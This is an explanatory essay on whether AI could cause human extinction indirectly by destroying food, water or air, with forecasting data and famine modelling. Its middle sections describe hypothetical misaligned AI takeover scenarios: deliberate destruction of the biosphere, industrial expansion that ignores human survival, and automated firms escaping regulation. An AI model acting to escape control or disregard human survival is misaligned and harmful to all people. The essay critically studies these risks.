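# Human extinction through the destruction of food, water and air

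## Extinction, collapse and catastrophe

Much of the research on human extinction concerns asteroids, nuclear war and engineered disease. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe a less direct route, in which an AI system or the growth of machine industry ruins harvests, water or the atmosphere, and people die out without being attacked. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute raised versions of this idea. In a summary of their arguments, Rose Hadshar and the institute list the possibilities that AI systems would use up resources people need to survive, or would change the environment, for instance by cooling it, until the Earth became uninhabitable.

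In this literature, a capable agent is a system that can pursue a goal over a long period, planning and adjusting its plans when something goes wrong. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A misaligned system is a much smaller problem if people can still switch it off, and the worry about extinction concerns systems that are capable, misaligned and out of control at once. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, treats this combination as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction. In one of the review's examples, a system might modify the Earth's environment on a large scale, and people might die because its goals gave no weight to their survival. The review adds that many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

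Most of the evidence on the indirect route to extinction comes from research on other subjects, such as famine, drought or the loss of species. Much of it is alarming, but most of it concerns outcomes in which a great many people survive, so it matters which outcome a finding is about.

### What the words cover

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity. Definitions differ on how large, but 10% of the world's population is the common reference point. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at 10% of the population. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, also use 10%, as an anchoring point and not a strict rule. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, reserve "global catastrophic risk" for a loss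 of 25% and call a loss of 10% "decimation"; both also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They chose 10% to mark a loss with some precedent and 25% to mark one without, but concede that the numbers are partly arbitrary. With about 8.2 billion people alive, these thresholds range from 10 million deaths to just over two billion, a difference of about two hundredfold.

In a civilisational collapse, humanity survives but loses the institutions and industry that support large populations. Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022) complain in *Climate change and the threat to civilization* that climate scientists have said little about when this would happen. They define collapse as the loss of a society's capacity to govern, above all to maintain security, the rule of law and supplies of food and water. Daily Nous reprinted this definition in *Philosophers Call for more Scientific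 Research on “Civilization Collapse”*. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* divides the concept into something that declines and a threshold below which basic functions are gone. A claim of collapse should specify both, so "food production will fall" is incomplete without a threshold.

Collapse and catastrophe can occur separately. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the 2022 forecasts, estimates that the Black Death killed about a fifth of humanity, yet kingdoms, courts and markets survived. A state can also fail without most of its people dying. Kemp and colleagues therefore treat mass death as a possible result of collapse rather than part of its definition. In a world of eight billion people whose food depends on fertiliser, diesel and shipping, collapse and mass death would probably happen close together, but a writer who relies on that link has to argue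 for it.

Extinction requires much more than collapse or catastrophe. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to be inadequate.

### Counting survivors

Percentages make these outcomes look closer together than they are. If 99% of people died, 82 million would survive, roughly the population of Germany.

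| Share of humanity that dies | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.38 billion |
| 25% | 6.15 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

Each further nine divides the number of survivors by ten. The last row comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, already mentioned, in which 169 people forecast disasters up to the year 2100. About half were experts in the relevant fields and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-range questions. Hadshar reports that the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. The second threshold is slightly weaker than literal extinction, since a few thousand people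 might still be alive. Whether they could carry on the species depends on the minimum viable population, the smallest group likely to persist for many generations, and estimates of that vary. The threshold is still very demanding, because if 99% of people died, the number of survivors would be more than sixteen thousand times too high to meet it.

In the tournament, informed people gave catastrophe and extinction quite different probabilities. The table gives the superforecasters' median probabilities for 2100. The last column divides the extinction median by the catastrophe median, which is only a rough guide to how likely they thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction.

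| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | about 1 in 9 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 1 in 6 |
| Causes outside human activity | 0.05% | 0.0043% | about 1 in 12 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | about 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | about 1 in 560 |

The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament. The last column varies by a factor of nearly a hundred, so how likely a risk is to cause a catastrophe is not a reliable guide to how likely it is to cause extinction. These forecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe but about a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

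*The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI's position is unusual because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors, whereas a war or a plague would not reach bunkers and remote islands. If that is the reason, the AI ratio does not carry over to the indirect route, because a ruined harvest does not target survivors. The sceptics in the tournament made the related argument that millions of people live very remotely and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. The forecasts can't settle the matter, because the question about AI covered every mechanism together.

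There are other reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The experts were gloomier, with medians of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction by 2100, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Accuracy over three years may also be a poor guide to accuracy about 2100. But both groups considered catastrophe much more likely than extinction, and that difference matters more here than the exact figures.

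### Why the last step needs its own evidence

Any sudden extinction would begin as a catastrophe, so evidence that billions would die establishes the first part of a case for extinction. But the people who would die last live in different places from those who would die first and depend on different things, so the same evidence may not apply to them. For example, a study of how a failed grain trade would affect cities that import their food has little bearing on a fishing village that does not buy food.

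If the world's harvest halves and half the population dies, the survivors have as much food per person as before, provided they can still farm and the harvest has stopped falling. Either condition might not hold, so an argument that famine would end in extinction needs evidence about these conditions, which an estimate of the first year's deaths doesn't provide.

Nuclear war is the clearest worked example. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that crop failure after a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, though another modelling group expects less soot and milder effects. Even the severe estimate leaves roughly three billion people alive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly damage humanity's ability to respond to other threats. The most credible route from catastrophe to extinction is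 that the first disaster leaves people exposed to a second. This would require a second disaster and some reason why the survivors would fail to cope with it. ÓhÉigeartaigh also expects ecosystem degradation to cause substantial global harm, but finds no direct path to extinction laid out in the literature surveyed.

A few people have tried to estimate the chance that a collapse would lead to extinction. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million. This figure comes from a related question displayed on the page of a question that the user lbiii (2024) opened. A small crowd was guessing about something nobody has seen, so I would not rely on the figure to the nearest percentage point, or perhaps even to the nearest ten.

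 Still, these forecasters were asked to suppose that about 95% of humanity had already died, and they thought survival the likelier result.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* warns that some studies estimate the chance of extinction, others estimate the chance of collapse or catastrophe, and some do not specify how severe an outcome they mean.

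### The trouble with "existential"

ÓhÉigeartaigh uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition of an existential risk as one that could either cause the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or severely and permanently damage its potential. The second part of the definition is broad and includes catastrophes that people survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three examples: a war or pandemic permanently reduces humanity to subsistence, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world, or climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves also notes that *Homo sapiens* could disappear by evolving into something else, which need not be a catastrophe.

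Measurable definitions of "existential" can include outcomes far short of extinction. According to Jhrosenberg in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, researchers on a follow-up to the tournament counted "unrecoverable collapse" as existential. One way to qualify was for the population to stay below one million for a million years. A lasting population of 820,000 would meet that test, although it is 164 times the tournament's threshold for extinction. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the word "existential" because, they argue, applying it requires first judging how bad other outcomes are compared with extinction.

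The problem is worse in writing on climate and ecology, because authors often don't define their terms. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, points to peer-reviewed papers that call global warming an "existential threat", or describe warming above 5°C as "beyond catastrophic", without defining these terms or explaining how the damage would lead to mass death. Readers can't tell whether such papers mean that humans might die out. Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *The existential risk space of climate change*, show that "existential" can mean many things. In a 2022 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, it refers among other things to the threat that rising seas pose to small island states and to the harm relocation can do to people's sense of place and identity. These are serious losses, but they are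 not human extinction. Huggel and colleagues propose that authors say whose existence is at stake, from a single person to all of humanity, and whether the threat is to survival or to basic needs.

Kemp argues that nobody knows whether ecological damage could lead to extinction, and criticizes two prominent optimists for answering easier questions. Toby Ord asked whether climate change would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and William MacAskill asked whether it would make large-scale agriculture impossible. Kemp is right that people could die out on a planet that remained habitable. The easier questions are still worth answering, because a "no" to either rules out one route to extinction.

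### Stocks and flows

A supply has a stock, which is the amount stored, and a flow, which is the amount that arrives over a given time. If the flow stops, how long people could last depends on the size of the stock compared with how fast they use it, just as a family that loses its wages can live on its savings until the monthly bills use them up.

The stock of food is mainly grain in silos and warehouses, and the flow is the harvest. The stock is small compared with what people eat in a year, so they soon feel the effects of a failed harvest. For water, rain and rivers are flows, while lakes, reservoirs and groundwater are stocks. Water stocks vary more from place to place, so a town above a large aquifer can get through a drought that empties a neighbouring town's reservoir. Contamination can also make a stock useless without reducing it.

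Unlike food, oxygen would last long after plants and plankton stopped producing it, because the atmosphere already holds so much. People would starve first, since they depend on the same plants and plankton for food. Anyone who argues that humanity would suffocate therefore has to explain what would remove the oxygen already in the air, whereas the loss of a few harvests would be enough to cause famine.

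## The argument that ruining food, water and air would end humanity

Writers who expect AI to end humanity by ruining its food, water or air disagree about why that would happen. A system might ruin them deliberately because its plans require people to be dead. It might ruin them while building something else, just as a company that clears a forest for a motorway harms the birds there without meaning to. Or a great many automated firms might together use up what people need because none of them can afford to stop. These explanations rely on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

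### Ruin on purpose

Nobody seems to have published a full statement of the version in which the destruction is deliberate. The most explicit example is in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, a 2022 Salon essay by the philosopher Émile Torres. Torres imagines giving a superintelligence, a system that outperforms every human at every kind of thinking, the single goal of world peace. It might launch all the world's nuclear weapons to destroy the biosphere, since without a biosphere there would be no people, and therefore no wars.

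This short example is meant to show how hard it is to state a goal safely. If the designers add a rule against obliterating all life, the system might put everyone in suspended animation instead, and every further rule leaves some other gap. Torres doesn't explain how nuclear weapons would destroy the whole biosphere, and this needs explaining because billions of people would survive even under the severe estimate of famine after a nuclear war.

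Other accounts contain only parts of the argument. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which the first would have reason to prevent. This explains why a system might want people dead or powerless, but not why it would destroy harvests rather than use a weapon. In Scientific American, a RAND study author briefly considers whether an AI could make the planet uninhabitable by changing its atmosphere. The Week's *AI*, an overview of worst cases, mentions water supplies, but in its scenario terrorists or dictators use AI to shut down infrastructure, which stalls the world economy. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, lists biological and chemical weapons, a crippling cyberattack and a ruinous centralisation of power, but does not mention food or ecosystems.

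One reason for the gap may be that many people who expect the worst don't think anyone can foresee the details. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they consider it impossible to predict the precise course of events once a superintelligence has escaped human control, yet they expect an outcome incompatible with human life. These views are consistent, since a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. But the beginner's confidence is based on a long record of games, and it covers only the result. Predicting that the grandmaster will win by taking the queen requires further support, as does predicting that a superintelligence would kill people through their food.

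### Ruin as a side effect

Most arguments that AI could cause human extinction don't depend on the AI wanting to kill anyone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers reason about AI risk, identifies 14 chains of argument, from 12 speakers, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. In the typical chain, the system acquires resources to pursue its own goals, most of its possible goals leave no place for people, and it ends up displacing them.

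*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) makes an argument of this kind. Goals are hard to specify, because concepts such as "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics. A system with a wrongly specified goal and no other constraints has an incentive to disrupt its environment, since it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources. People need that environment to survive, and would probably object even to disruptions they could survive. Designers cannot easily restrict the system, because any restriction is also part of the environment it is altering. The argument applies to arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which is an idealisation, and leaves open how much power a real system would need before people started to die.

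Torres applies the same reasoning to other species and calls superintelligence an environmental risk. If a system that gathers resources without restraint would end the human species, it would probably end most other species too. For example, a system told to cure cancer might turn the whole planet into laboratories.

*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an indifferent AI can harvest energy from both the sun and the biosphere, if the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to collect. This responds to the objection that an AI would have better places to look for resources, since the sun gives off vastly more energy than life on Earth contains.

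AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to general readers, applies this reasoning to survivors in remote places. Sceptics in the forecasting tournament had argued that an AI would have little incentive to hunt them down. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that these people would pose no threat and that an AI might never target them. It argues that they would die anyway, because a superintelligence with uncontested control of the world could expand its industry exponentially, doubling it much faster than human economies double. Ten doublings multiply an industry about a thousandfold, and twenty about a millionfold. A nuclear explosion is limited by its blast radius and a pandemic by immunity, but this growth would stop only when it ran out of matter and energy in the solar system.

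The article gives examples of what the growth might involve. The system might capture all the sun's energy, cover the Earth's surface with factories and scorch it with waste heat, cool the planet to make computing more efficient, or take the planet apart for raw materials. The article's argument doesn't depend on any one of these. People can live in only a narrow range of conditions, and a system that shapes the planet for other purposes would keep conditions in that range only by luck. This inference is reasonable for a system able to rebuild a planet, but it doesn't apply to one that can only damage it.

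AISafety.info states that people might survive if nobody builds a superintelligence, if its makers align it or keep it under control, if something stops it partway through a takeover, or if it gives even a little weight to human survival. The argument therefore covers only what happens after an AI has taken over. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects that people would fight back, and considers it unlikely that explosive industrial growth would kill them passively and incidentally. For that to happen, people would have to lose virtually all their power almost at once. If Levin is right, most deaths would occur during the struggle for control, and industrial growth would at most kill the survivors.

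The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the system gives no weight at all to human survival. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that industrial expansion would kill everyone if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. The AIs might therefore keep people alive if they had even a very weak preference for human survival, or if they made a bargain with another powerful party that cared about it.

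Greenblatt lists ways in which a weak preference could fail to protect people. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered a great deal to them. Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to coordinate, so that any one that spared people would fall behind. Or a system might never act on so small a priority, as often happens in human organisations. He guesses that there is about an 85% chance of a weak motive to keep people alive and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, which gives roughly a 70% chance that it exists and suffices. After some adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15% if misaligned AIs take over, and the chance of extinction from all causes at about 25%. He describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. A commenter on the same page puts the chance that the AIs would care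 even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make Greenblatt's figures much too optimistic.

A system with a weak motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter, because preserving the Earth would take more resources than preserving its inhabitants. So destroying every natural source of food, water and air would not necessarily mean extinction, although the survivors would depend entirely on whatever ran the shelter.

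### The production web

Both versions so far involve one or a few systems whose goals leave people out. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to make the argument without blaming any particular system in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that many powerful parties coexist. The post's main story describes what Critch calls the production web.

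The story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and companies that hold back from using it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Robotic manufacturers join them, and eventually the group needs nothing from any company outside it. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, giving them generous retirement packages.

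For a while people do very well. Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes the companies hard to challenge in court, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers. The companies switch to their own digital currencies, so regulators can no longer follow the transactions. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then have less and less reason to please anyone. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines don't, gradually run out or become unusable, "until humans can no longer survive."

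Critch retells the story with different details. In one variant, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, and the stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war against them and the people who rely on them. Critch's main point is that the ending is the same each time. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. Competitive pressure works similarly in the production web, because it replaces any company that slows down with one that doesn't. Aligning or shutting down a single company would not change the outcome, and Critch thinks it may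 be easier to change the rules under which all of them compete.

Critch describes the economics in much more detail than the ecology, which gets one sentence in each variant of the story. Critch does not say how the companies would use up the atmosphere's large stock of oxygen. When food runs short, its price rises, and a company that still has human customers or owners can make money by growing more. The companies will ignore the shortage only if hungry people no longer have anything to offer them and no longer control them. Both conditions are met in Critch's story, where people lose their economic and political power before food runs short. The loss of farmland then kills them mainly because they can no longer do anything about it.

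The production web also blurs a distinction made in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda for research on AI and human survival. *ARCHES* calls an AI system "unsurvivable" if deploying it would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. It adds that humanity could also die out while still able to save itself, if it failed to act at every opportunity. For most of Critch's story, people can still save themselves, since governments acting together could rein in the companies. Near the end, survival becomes impossible, but nobody in the story can tell exactly when.

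### Four premises

With the motives and the scenery removed, the versions come down to one argument:

1. Everyone depends on food, water and air.
2. Damage could extend to food, water or air everywhere (reach).
3. The damage would come faster than people could adapt (speed).
4. No group able to continue the species would survive (completeness).
5. Therefore humanity would die out.

The deliberate version adds the premise that ruining food, water and air would take an agent less effort or risk than attacking people directly. Without this premise, an agent that wanted people dead might be able to use this method but have no reason to choose it.

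The dependence in the first line is biological. People need calories and drinkable water, but these don't strictly have to come from fields and rivers. Evidence of damage to fields and rivers therefore has to be combined with evidence that people could not get food and water in some other way. Greenblatt's shelter is an extreme example of such an alternative.

For the damage to reach everyone, no place can keep enough food, water and air to serve as a refuge. No single resource has to fail across the whole planet, because people in one place could run out of water while people elsewhere ran out of food. After a sudden catastrophe, a refuge has to last only until conditions improve, but if the damage is permanent, it has to last indefinitely.

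Completeness is nearly the same claim as the conclusion, since humanity will eventually die out if no group able to continue the species survives. Reach and speed matter mainly as reasons to believe in completeness, but they don't prove it. A well-stocked community might survive even if every harvest on Earth failed within a year. Completeness can also hold without speed, if conditions worsen for centuries and never recover.

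That is why the damage doesn't have to be fast in the side-effect versions. Greenblatt counts an extinction as caused by AI takeover if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover, or about ten generations. Slow damage gives people time to adapt, so it would have to continue until no adaptation was enough, and people would have to be unable to stop it. In the AISafety.info argument, they can't stop it because a superintelligence already controls the world. In Critch's story, they can't because they depend on the companies and the companies are well defended.

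The side-effect argument doesn't need the cost premise either. A system that ruins farmland while building factories isn't trying to kill people, so it hasn't compared famine with other ways of killing them. The argument depends instead on how much the system would have to give up to spare people, compared with how strong its motive is to spare them. Greenblatt's estimates apply to this comparison. If the system would have to give up very little, the side-effect argument is weaker, but the deliberate version is unaffected because the agent wants people dead.

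| Premise | Deliberate | Side effect of building | Production web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Needed | Needed; growth is meant to supply it | Needed; growth is meant to supply it |
| Speed | Needed, unless people are already powerless | Not needed if the damage persists | Not needed if the damage persists |
| Completeness | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Cost | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Something else | A wish to have people dead | Little or no motive to spare people | Competition that nobody can halt |

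Research on famine, water or the atmosphere can test reach and completeness for every version of the argument. It provides much less evidence about the bottom row, which concerns how future AI systems and the firms that use them would behave. The argument depends on the premises in that row as well as the others, so showing that the biosphere could fail everywhere would not show that any AI would make it fail.

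### From a first harm to the last death

The premises describe how severe the damage must be, but not how it would happen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the process into steps. A hazardous process involving AI begins and has serious real-world effects. The effects spread widely, and people fail to stop them. A civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need, and the result is extinction or some other permanent loss. Each transition needs its own evidence, because evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

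Their examples concern electricity, communications, logistics and similar services, and none of the broad pathways to catastrophe they list is ecological. But the same steps can describe a failing food supply. Suppose an AI system damages the crops in one region. Anyone who argues that this would lead to extinction has to explain how the damage reaches other regions, why nobody contains it, why the resulting famine kills so many people, and why the survivors can't feed themselves.

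A long chain of events is less likely than it feels. If a path has six steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has about a 53% chance. At 70% per step, the chance is about 12%. This multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent, but each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which can make later steps much likelier than they look in isolation. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards that seem separate may rely on the same communications or infrastructure and fail together. For instance, two water plants on the same power grid are poor backups for each other in a blackout.

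Sienicki and Sienicki also give the last part of the chain a simple formula. If *C* is the catastrophe and *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids extinction once *C* has happened, then

P(extinction through *C*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*).

The superforecasters in the tournament thought extinction from AI was about a sixth as likely as an AI catastrophe. If every such extinction followed a catastrophe, *Q* would be very roughly 0.8, though that figure covers every way AI might kill people, not just the indirect route. The formula also leaves out any extinction that happens without *C*. A slow decline like the one in Critch's story might never include a sudden catastrophe, and would then need a separate term.

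Intervention fails differently in each of the three versions. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an off switch may not be enough, because a harmful process can involve several systems at once and people may be unwilling to shut down a system that runs essential services. In Critch's version, governments face this second difficulty when they contemplate civil war. Even a successful shutdown would not repair earlier damage, which could matter a great deal for soil or groundwater. In the AISafety.info argument, the takeover comes first, so intervention has already failed when the environmental damage begins. Unless the deliberate version also assumes a takeover, people could still respond when the agent began to ruin harvests. The agent would therefore need speed to outpace or defeat their response.

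A society can rebuild its institutions after a collapse, but extinction is irreversible, so some people must survive throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating a failure to recover by a certain date as proof that recovery is impossible. A community that is still hungry and shrinking twenty years after a famine might die out or stabilise at a lower number. In the side-effect versions, the damage continues without a break, so survivors have no quieter period in which to rebuild. A single blow to the food supply does leave such a period, so an agent relying on a single blow would have to either kill everyone before the first good harvest or ruin that harvest too.

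## How far and how fast the food supply could fall

Whether a single blow to the food supply could starve everyone before the next good harvest depends on how much food the world stores and how much of a harvest people can do without. The evidence on both is decent, because the United Nations regularly counts the world's grain and researchers have modelled harvests far worse than any on record.

### Where the calories come from

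In 2010, the base year for the most detailed famine model, the world's food supply was about 2,855 kilocalories (kcal) per person per day, including food that households threw away. Cereals provided about half of this. Vegetables, fruit, roots, tubers and nuts provided 31%, and animal products, including fish, provided 18%. Wild fish from the sea provided only about 0.5%, so more fishing would do little to replace a failed harvest.

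Farmers also depend heavily on a few crops. In *Down the Hunger Spiral*, an essay on how the food system might collapse, Tzachor estimates that wheat, maize, rice and soybeans take up roughly half of the world's cropland.

Much of the cereal harvest goes to animals, fuel and other uses rather than to food for people. *Food Outlook* (2025), a market review by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, forecast that the world would use 803 million tonnes of wheat in 2025/26, of which people would eat 547 million. Of 1,574 million tonnes of coarse grains, such as maize and barley, people would eat only 234 million, while animals would eat 927 million and fuel and other uses would take 414 million. Across wheat and coarse grains, animals would eat about 40% more than people.

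Feed grain serves as an unplanned food reserve. Animals turn only part of the calories in their feed into meat, milk and eggs, so a hungry country can gain food by slaughtering them and eating the grain itself. New England's farmers did something similar after Mount Tambora erupted in 1815. When their crops failed, they sold livestock they could no longer feed, and people began eating fish they had previously found unpalatable.

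### How long the stocks would last

In November, FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) forecast a cereal harvest of 2,999 million tonnes for the year, the second largest on record, and use of 2,971 million tonnes by people, animals and industry. It expected stocks to rise by 17.2 million tonnes, or 1.8%, which implies a total of about 970 million tonnes when the season ends in 2027. The September forecast for those stocks was 947 million tonnes, according to the Emirati news agency WAM's *Global maize, wheat and rice output projected to fall from record levels* (2026).

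A kilogram of cereal contains about 3,500 kcal, and planners often assume that people need an average of 2,100 kcal a day. If 8.2 billion people lived on stored cereals alone, the stocks would last

(970 billion kg × 3,500 kcal per kg) ÷ (8.2 billion people × 2,100 kcal per day) ≈ 197 days,

or about six and a half months. With a round 900 million tonnes, the answer would be six months. But at the present rate of use, the 970 million tonnes would last just under four months, because animals and fuel plants would go on taking their share. How quickly people stopped feeding grain to animals would therefore matter almost as much as how much grain they had.

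*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a review first written for a United Nations panel, cites an older estimate that the world stores enough food to last about nine months.

The estimate of six and a half months assumes that people share the grain perfectly and waste none of it. In practice, farmers have to keep some as seed for the next crop, some spoils, and cooks throw some away. Someone has to move the rest to where it is needed, and households and governments tend to hoard when they expect a shortage. People also need protein, fats and vitamins that a diet of stored cereals would not fully provide. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out all the other food in the world's shops and barns. It also uses stocks at the end of a crop season, which are low because the next harvest has not yet come in.

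The location of the grain also matters a great deal. FAO attributes most of the expected rise in stocks to wheat piling up in Russia and Ukraine because export routes are disrupted. The world total has risen partly because importing countries can't get the grain.

How long stored food would last also depends on the season and the country. In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) calculated how long the United States could live on its own supplies if every crop died at once. Stored crops could feed the country for 21 to 22 months if the loss came in September, just before farmers harvest most of the maize and soybeans, and for almost 70 months if it came in December. Both figures assume that people cut waste sharply, average 2,100 kcal a day and use no edible crops for animal feed or biofuel. Slaughtering the country's chickens, pigs and cattle would add only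 about six weeks, because much of the meat would spoil before anyone could process and store it.

The United States has much more stored food per person than most countries. If its stocks would last nearly two years even at their lowest, while the world average is about half a year, many other countries must have much less than half a year's supply. A sudden loss of all harvests would therefore cause famine in some places more than a year before others ran out of stored food.

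### What a lost harvest means

A harvest of three billion tonnes contains enough calories to feed about 13.7 billion people for a year at 2,100 kcal a day. A tenth of that harvest could feed about 1.4 billion people, and a hundredth about 140 million.

These figures are not death tolls. After a 10% loss, grain prices would rise, so farmers would keep fewer animals and fuel makers would buy less maize, which would free grain for people. If people ate all the grain that remained, cereals alone could feed all 8.2 billion of them until the harvest had fallen by about 40%. But Tzachor's essay reports 821 million undernourished people at a time when the world had more than enough food. People who can't afford food can starve even when there is plenty, so a loss well below 40% could kill a great many people.

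Stocks can fill part of the gap left by a bad harvest. If the harvest covers a fraction *f* of what people need, and the stocks alone would last *S* months, the two together last *S* ÷ (1 − *f*) months. The table uses the 2026 figures and assumes the same loss every year, perfect sharing, no waste, no feed or fuel use, and no deaths.

| Cereal harvest lost | People the rest could feed | How long stocks could fill the gap |
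|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 billion | No gap |
| 40% | 8.2 billion | No gap |
| 50% | 6.8 billion | About 39 months |
| 70% | 4.1 billion | About 13 months |
| 90% | 1.4 billion | About 8 months |
| 100% | None | About 6.5 months |

After a 50% loss, food stocks would give a world that shared its grain about three years to plant different crops or find other food. A 90% loss and a total loss would both empty the stores within the first year, but after a 90% loss the fields would still produce enough to feed more than a billion people.

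### Famine after a nuclear war

The most severe loss of food that researchers have modelled in detail would follow a nuclear war. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The soot would spread around the world, block sunlight for years and cool the ground, an effect known as nuclear winter. Jehn reports that in a comprehensive 2022 model of the food system, the famine could kill more people than the war itself.

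The study covers six amounts of soot. Five of them, from 5 to 47 million tonnes, represent wars between India and Pakistan. The sixth, 150 million tonnes, represents a war between the United States, its allies and Russia. A climate model calculated how each amount would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight. Peak cooling over cropland ranged from 1.5°C with the least soot to 14.8°C with the most.

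The researchers then put these conditions into a crop model to estimate the yields of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They applied the average loss to all other crops and used a separate model for the fish catch. They also estimated how the loss of pasture and feed would affect livestock.

Finally, the researchers worked out how many people each country could feed. They assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year and that no food would cross borders. They then divided each country's second-year food so that as many people as possible received 1,911 kcal a day and everyone else received nothing. The published death toll is the number of people left without a ration. This is a reasonable way to estimate how many would starve, but the researchers did not simulate how a famine would unfold.

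These are the results if people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010.

| Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths from the war | People without food at the end of year two | Share without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
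| 37 | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

In the smallest case, the calories from the world's main crops fall by an average of 7% over the first five years, which would exceed the largest drop since records began in 1961. With 47 million tonnes of soot the loss reaches 50%, and with 150 million tonnes it reaches about 90% in the third and fourth years. The disruption lasts about a decade. The count of deaths stops at the end of the second year, before production reaches its lowest point in the largest case, so the toll could continue to rise.

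In the middle of the range, the outcome depends heavily on how people behave. If a war produced 47 million tonnes of soot and countries closed their borders, 2.5 billion people would be left without food. The same war would leave enough for everyone if people ate all the feed grain, wasted nothing at home and shared food evenly across the world. People probably wouldn't manage this after a nuclear war, but it means that physical scarcity alone would not explain those 2.5 billion deaths.

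Closed borders greatly increase the death toll in the smaller cases, but in the largest case they are part of the reason there are survivors. Total food calories fall by about 77% in that case, so an equal share would be about 650 kcal per person per day, well below what a resting body uses. If people kept dividing the food equally, nearly everyone would starve. In the model, about 1.36 billion people still have a ration because countries keep their own food and each country gives full rations to some people and none to others.

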